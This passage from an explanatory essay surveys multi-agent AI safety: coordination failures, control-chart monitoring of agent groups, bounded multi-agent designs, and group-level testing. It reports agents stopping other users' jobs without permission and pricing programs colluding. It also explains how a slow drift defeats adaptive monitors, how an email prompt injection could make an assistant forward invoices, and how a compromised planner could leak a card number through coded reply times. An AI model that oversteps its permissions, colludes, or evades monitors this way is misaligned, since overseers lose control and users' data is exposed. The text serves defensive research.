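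The groups failed for several reasons. In the computing task, many agents never acted. As groups grew from four to 16 members, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between four and seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group could score well even when one of its members was treated badly.

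In the food and travel task, the problem was late information. Almost every special request reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it in time in only about half to two-thirds of cases. In the rest, the message was still waiting when the agent paid.

More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not send messages did better than those that could, with 81 per cent against 70 per cent in the runs where both were tested. The agents without messaging could still read and write shared patient notes, so they could influence one another through their environment, as ants do with scent.

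Agents that run on the same model can also crowd onto the same resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each had a job and chose between resource A, with room for six jobs, and resource B, with room for two. With one of the models, after the agents received the same record of an earlier success, all nine chose A in all 24 runs, so they completed six jobs and left B empty. In another version, each agent also received a private random number between 0 and 1 and was told to choose B if the number was below 0.22. If every agent followed this rule and otherwise chose A, the group would complete about 7.4 jobs on average, because the random numbers let identical agents act differently.

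Which remedy helped depended on the failure. In the computing task, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first. With four or eight users, these groups did better than the coordinator. When the researchers reran food and travel tasks that had gone wrong, letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference. Opus 5 agents met the request in 47 per cent of these runs, against 46 per cent with no change. A rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73 per cent. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the agents' success from 71 to 95 per cent. The coordinator scored 84 per cent without those instructions, so comparing it with the 95 per cent favours the separate agents.

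A coordinator or leader may not be available when the users are strangers or competitors, because they would have to agree on who runs it and trust it with their plans. A rule in the shared platform, like the block on early payment, needs less trust because it does not prioritize one user's request over another's.

### Watching a group that keeps changing

If nobody can predict a group's behaviour from its rules, its operator can at least watch for unusual changes. Factories have long used *control charts* for this. An engineer measures something repeatedly while the process is working well, calculates the average and standard deviation, and sets an alarm for later measurements that are too far from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, a limit of three standard deviations triggers an alarm below 7 or above 13.

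In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) adapt this method to language-model agents. They regularly ask every agent the same questions and turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then compare the whole group's answers at different times and reduce the differences to a single number, which they plot on the chart.

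Agents that learn will change even when nothing is wrong. The researchers simulated five agents that asked one another 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. A chart with fixed limits soon gave repeated false alarms because the agents were learning the new answers. An *adaptive* chart, which recalculated its limits from the latest 200 measurements, mostly avoided these false alarms.

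But an adaptive chart can also adjust to an attack. The researchers made one agent start giving a meaningless fixed reply to some questions, until it did so 75 per cent of the time. When this change took ten steps, the chart raised an alarm. When it took 800 steps, its limits shifted along with the group's behaviour, and the measurements stayed mostly inside them. The slow attack also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

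For example, suppose the measurement normally varies with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker raises it by 0.01 at each step. The average of the latest 200 measurements is then about 1 unit below the current level, and the alarm limit is about 3.5 units above that average. After 1000 steps the measurement has moved 10 units. A sudden jump of that size would set off the alarm at once, but the slow drift alone never brings the measurement close to the limit.

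Helm and colleagues prove that a sufficiently slow attacker can always get past an adaptive chart, up to some maximum amount of harm. They suspect, but have not proved, that any monitor will either raise false alarms about learning or miss slow attacks. An operator may be able to reduce the problem by treating some questions separately. In the simulation, the answers to 40 of the 50 questions never changed, so a fixed limit on wrong answers to those questions would not cause false alarms about learning. This limit would miss an attacker that answered those 40 correctly and lied only about the other 10.

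## Is AI made of many limited parts easier to understand and control?

Most of the agents in those experiments ran on general-purpose models that could do far more than their part of the job. Some researchers propose building AI from deliberately limited parts instead. They hope people could then check each part, read what passes between the parts, and stop one without stopping the rest.

### From services to bounded agents

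Eric Drexler, who designed markets for computer programs with Mark Miller in the 1980s, later questioned the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes an alternative called *Comprehensive AI Services*, a large collection of AI systems that each perform one kind of task. Together they could do anything a single general system could, because one of the services would be to develop new services.

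A service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources and time. In Drexler's example, a good translation system may need to know a lot about history, psychology and engineering, but it receives a text, returns a translation and stops. Acquiring more computers or resisting shutdown would not help it do that. Developers can test a finished service thoroughly if the learning happens in a separate system, and independent services can check one another's work.

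Drexler did not think this removed the danger. There is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Interacting services may together behave like an agent with goals nobody intended, and people could deliberately use the services to build a dangerous agent.

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea for AI that plans and acts. In a *bounded multi-agent system*, the designer limits every agent's abilities, permissions and resources. The right limit depends on how the agent works. For example, a chess program that looks up stored positions gets worse with less memory, while one that searches ahead gets worse with less computing time.

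Their design has five main features:

- *Narrow scope:* each agent has a small, clearly described job.
- *Typed interfaces:* agents exchange information in a fixed form, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer.
- *Limited permissions:* an agent can use only the data and tools its job requires.
- *Readable messages:* people can see and record what agents tell one another.
- *Separate verification:* engineers check each agent against a short description of what it may receive, do and return.

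### An assistant in three parts

Hyland and colleagues apply this to a company's AI assistant. They warn against a single agent that can read private data, read untrusted web content and communicate freely with the outside world. A stranger could email such an agent an instruction to forward last month's invoices, and the agent might obey. This attack is called *prompt injection*. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites findings by OpenAI and Anthropic that prompt injection can do more damage when the agent also has powerful tools.

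An assistant that answers requests for meetings could be split like this:

| Part | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | No | Yes | No |
| Planner | Yes | No | No |
| Sender | No | No | Yes |

The reader turns each email into a form with three fields: one of three types of request, one of 365 dates and one of 16 starting times. The planner compares the form with the user's calendar and returns "yes", "no" or a different time. The sender puts that answer into a standard reply. The form has no field for an instruction about invoices, so the instruction never reaches the planner. If the email misleads the reader, the worst result is an unwanted meeting.

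There are only 3 × 365 × 16 = 17,520 possible forms, so an ordinary program could test the planner on every one for a given calendar, which would be impossible with free text.

An attacker who gained control of the planner could still leak data by using the 16 possible times as a code. Each reply would carry 4 bits of information, and a 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so 14 replies could reveal it. Limiting the number of replies to each address would slow the leak. But if someone added a "notes" field for convenience, the stranger's instruction could pass through it to the planner.

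The split assistant is also less useful than a single agent because it can't write a reply that draws on both the details of the email and the user's documents. Hyland and colleagues accept that limits reduce what a system can do with a given amount of computing, and think the added safety is worth it.

### Objections to limited parts

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, when a telephone line is busy, call waiting signals a second call, while voicemail answers it. Each feature works alone, but together they give conflicting instructions for the same call. Software engineers have studied such conflicts for decades. The teams that missed sepsis cases showed that AI agents can also do their own parts while the whole program causes harm.

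Hyland and colleagues agree that a group may be harder to predict than a single model, but argue that it may still be easier to govern because people can read the messages between agents much more easily than the millions of numbers inside a large model. This is convincing for the meeting assistant, but less so for agents that exchange free text or influence one another through shared files. Agents with little room for messages might also develop codes that people can't read, which Hyland and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Somebody also has to read the records, and the management writer Tom Davenport (2026) estimates in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents.

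Another objection is that some tasks need general ability. Scientific research and strategic planning may not divide into narrow jobs, and a specialist may fail when conditions change. Hyland and colleagues would send such tasks to a more general agent or a person, and would train narrow agents to recognise when a task is beyond them. The experiments support using different arrangements for different tasks, since teams did better than single agents at financial analysis but much worse at planning in Minecraft. But tasks sent to the general agent lose the protection of narrow scope, and these may include the ones where mistakes matter most.

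Useful and dangerous abilities also overlap. An agent that can find security flaws in order to fix them can also find them for an attacker. Hyland and colleagues propose separating knowledge from authority, planning from execution, and proposals from approval. An agent could then report a flaw without having access to the affected computers. Good evidence supports this kind of limit, because computer security has long relied on giving each program only the permissions it needs, a principle Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975.

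It is much less clear how to limit an agent's abilities. Nobody knows whether a designer can restrict one ability, such as planning, without the agent compensating with others. Hyland and colleagues also cite research in which training a model on a narrow task caused harmful behaviour on other tasks. If all three parts of the meeting assistant run on the same general-purpose model, each part has narrow permissions but broad abilities, and a mistake in the permissions could let a part use any of those abilities.

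Finally, the coordinator could itself become a single powerful system if it assigns all the work and sees all the information. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving coordinators narrow mandates and published rules for assigning work, having several coordinators check one another, and leaving decisions to humans where safety is at stake. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a central "governor" that enforces budgets and stops runaway activity, but warns that such controls may create single points of failure.

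MAKER, the system that solved the million-move puzzle, shows that an ordinary program can coordinate a very long task if someone supplies the plan. The sepsis experiment is less encouraging, because its teams did best with a safety lead that could change any file, and a bounded system is supposed to avoid such broad authority. A lead that could read every file and stop the work, but not change anything, might be a reasonable compromise, though the experiment did not test one.

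### What firms, markets and organisms can teach

Much of the remaining argument is by analogy. Hyland and colleagues point out that organisms, firms, scientific communities and markets all do things that none of their members could do alone. They add that people have long experience of governing institutions but very little of governing large AI models.

The analogy is good evidence that limited parts can form a capable whole, but not that the whole will be safe. A tiger can hunt even though none of its cells can. Markets and power grids have well-understood parts and experienced regulators, and they still produced the crash of 2010 and the blackout of 2025.

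Human institutions also depend on facts about people that may not hold for AI agents. A trader who cheats can lose money, a reputation or a job, but if an agent gets a bad reputation, its owner can start a copy under a new name. One owner can also run thousands of agents that pretend to be independent voters, which is known as a *Sybil attack*. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Hyland and colleagues also borrow redundancy from nature and society. Several agents can check the same work, but as with backup controllers and MAKER's votes, this helps much less if the agents tend to fail together. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that shared training data or tools can make this happen.

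### Does competition favour limited parts?

Even if limited parts are safer, companies may not choose them. The writer Gwern Branwen makes this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A *tool AI* gives people information and leaves the action to them, while an *agent AI* acts on its own. Branwen argues that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs for two reasons.

One reason to remove human checks is speed. Suppose a decision takes 100 seconds, including 50 for a person to check it. Making the AI's share ten times faster reduces the total only to 55 seconds, and even an instant AI would leave the 50-second check. A competitor that removes the person avoids this limit. The person may also stop adding much. In chess tournaments where people and programs played as teams, people at first improved on the programs' choices, but by about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes.

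The other reason is that agents can be more intelligent. An agent that can choose which data to collect, or how long to work on a problem, can learn more from the same resources. It can also do whatever a tool does by giving an answer and taking no further action. In practice, the difference between a tool and an agent can be small. A navigation app only gives advice, but so many drivers follow it that it changes the traffic, and Branwen notes that it may cause jams like those in Braess's example.

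This argument applies most directly to AI that only gives advice. The agents that Hyland and colleagues propose can act within their permissions, but every form, approval and handover takes time, so a company that removes these steps may gain an advantage. Drexler replies that this pressure is weak for strategic decisions, where speed matters less and people can judge the advice. But he expects people to hand over control of many fast decisions, such as those in trading or on a battlefield.

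Using smaller models may be cheaper. Suppose a general model costs 10 pence per task, while a small model costs 1 penny, handles 90 per cent of tasks and passes the rest to the general model. The average cost is then 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 pence. If coordinating the two models costs another 8 pence per task, the saving disappears. Hyland and colleagues concede that this can happen, and that developers have so far favoured single general systems, which let one product serve many uses and improve predictably with scale.

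The evidence from 2026 mostly fits Branwen's prediction. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that organisations already use general-purpose agents to answer customers, process documents and write software. Developers now train models specifically to plan and use tools, and the models' ability to work alone has grown rapidly since late 2024. Companies also run more agents together, though this does not mean that each agent is more limited. Davenport describes a group of about 10,000 that OpenAI set to work on a single mathematical problem.

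There are some signs of movement the other way. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, reports growing interest in designs that separate functions such as perception, reasoning and memory, after an early preference for single end-to-end systems in self-driving cars. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) cites advice from the database company MongoDB to give agents more authority in stages. Neither work counts how many products follow such designs. On this evidence, businesses are interested in limiting what agents are permitted to do, but there is little sign that developers want to limit agents' capabilities.

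### Abilities and harms that no single agent has

Hyland and colleagues see a capable group of limited agents as a goal. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that such a group could also arise by accident. Most safety research assumes that a single system will be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. The team's *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that a network of less general agents might get there first, by passing each task to whichever agent has the right skill or tool.

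In one of their examples, an agent has to write a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. None of the four could produce the report alone. A network with enough such combinations could become an AGI without anyone deciding to build one. This might happen gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. Tests of the individual agents would not detect it.

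Tomašev and colleagues would therefore look for tasks that a group can solve but its best member can't, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They propose four layers of defence: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The markets would be separate from the open Internet and the real financial system, and people would check agents' actions before they affect the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that agent economies can also arise spontaneously without this separation, and treats this as the default.

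The hypothesis remains speculative. Individual models have become much more capable since Tomašev and colleagues wrote, which makes it more likely that a single system could become general without a network. But groups of capable agents would still need monitoring, because together they could do more than any one of them.

A group can also cause harm without any unusual ability. Hammond, Chan and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), distinguish three ways for it to fail:

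- *Miscoordination:* agents with compatible goals fail to work together.
- *Conflict:* agents with different goals harm one another or waste resources.
- *Collusion:* agents cooperate when people would want them to compete.

One of the report's case studies concerns collusion between pricing programs at German petrol stations. Testing one program on its own may not reveal such collusion. Suppose a program always matches the price at the station across the road. Alone, it looks harmless, and even keeps prices down if the other station is cheap. But if both stations use it, neither can win customers by cutting its price, so both have a reason to keep prices high.

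Agents that behave well may also lose out to agents that don't. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a catch. If a tenth of the obedient captains change their minds after each such trip, fewer than half the boats will turn back after six trips. The same thing could happen with AI agents even if no agent changed its behaviour, because their owners could replace them with agents that earn more.

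Bariach and Law call a population of agents an *unruly swarm* if aligning each agent with human values doesn't make the population's behaviour predictable. They want as much investment in the rules and incentives between agents as in the agents themselves. In the fishing example, suppose a catch is worth £100 and the authorities fine one offender in five. A fine of more than £500 would make it unprofitable to ignore the warning. The essay is a thought experiment and can't show how common such pressures will be. Still, it exposes a weakness in the case for bounded agents, because a limit that costs its owner money may not last unless competitors have to accept it too.

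### Testing the whole system

One of the main attractions of a bounded system is that its parts can be checked separately, so it matters how much those checks miss. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) identifies five assumptions of ordinary software testing that AI agents can violate.

| Usual assumption | What happens with agents | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| The same test gives the same result | Chance and changes in available tools alter the result | Repeated runs and a range of acceptable results |
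| Tests of parts and a few combinations are enough | Failures often arise between parts | Whole tasks, from start to finish |
| Requirements are exact | Instructions such as "use tools safely" depend on the situation | Clear limits and realistic scenarios |
| Surroundings are stable | Data, services and people change | Simulations, hostile conditions and monitoring |
| A system that passes stays correct | Memory and updates change how agents behave | New tests after release |

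Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 105 were mainly about how agents behave and only 14 were mainly about whether a system stays valid over time. These counts don't measure the quality of the research.

A group needs further tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends looking for behaviour that arises between agents even when each has passed its own safety evaluation, and testing across systems that share models or tools, since those systems could all fail together. Testers should also vary the group's size and membership, because a rule that works for ten robots may fail for eleven. Some members should be faulty or hostile. To look for a patchwork AGI, testers would also have to compare the group's abilities with those of its best member.

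The number of combinations is a serious obstacle to testing. A system with 20 parts, each available in three versions, has about 3.5 billion possible configurations. Software engineers deal with this by testing every pair of versions from different parts, rather than every configuration. There are 1710 such pairs, but each configuration contains 190 of them, so fewer than 20 well-chosen configurations can cover them all. This would find the conflict between call waiting and voicemail, but could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular parts are combined. With language-model agents, testers would also have to run each configuration many times.

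Even extensive testing can't establish the reliability that some uses require. Sifakis puts the standard for safety-critical systems at about one failure in 100 million hours. To be 95 per cent confident from tests alone that a system meets it, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure. With 10,000 copies running day and night, that would take more than three years, and an update could make the results out of date.

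Splitting the system can make its reliability easier to check. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a simple safety program blocks all but one in 10,000 of those errors. Together they meet the standard, and checking these figures takes only about 30,000 hours for the agent and 30,000 trials for the safety program. This is a strong argument for separate parts, but it holds only if the safety program is no more likely to fail on the agent's real errors than on those in the trials. Sifakis concludes that AI components alone can't currently guarantee such reliability, which is a reason to use a conventional safety program that engineers can prove correct.

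Who can run such tests depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. A company that owns every agent can test the whole system and switch it off. When several companies share a platform under common rules, each can test its own agents but needs the others' cooperation to test the rest. On the open Internet, agents interact with others whose owners are unknown, and no organisation can test all the combinations or stop all the agents if something goes wrong.
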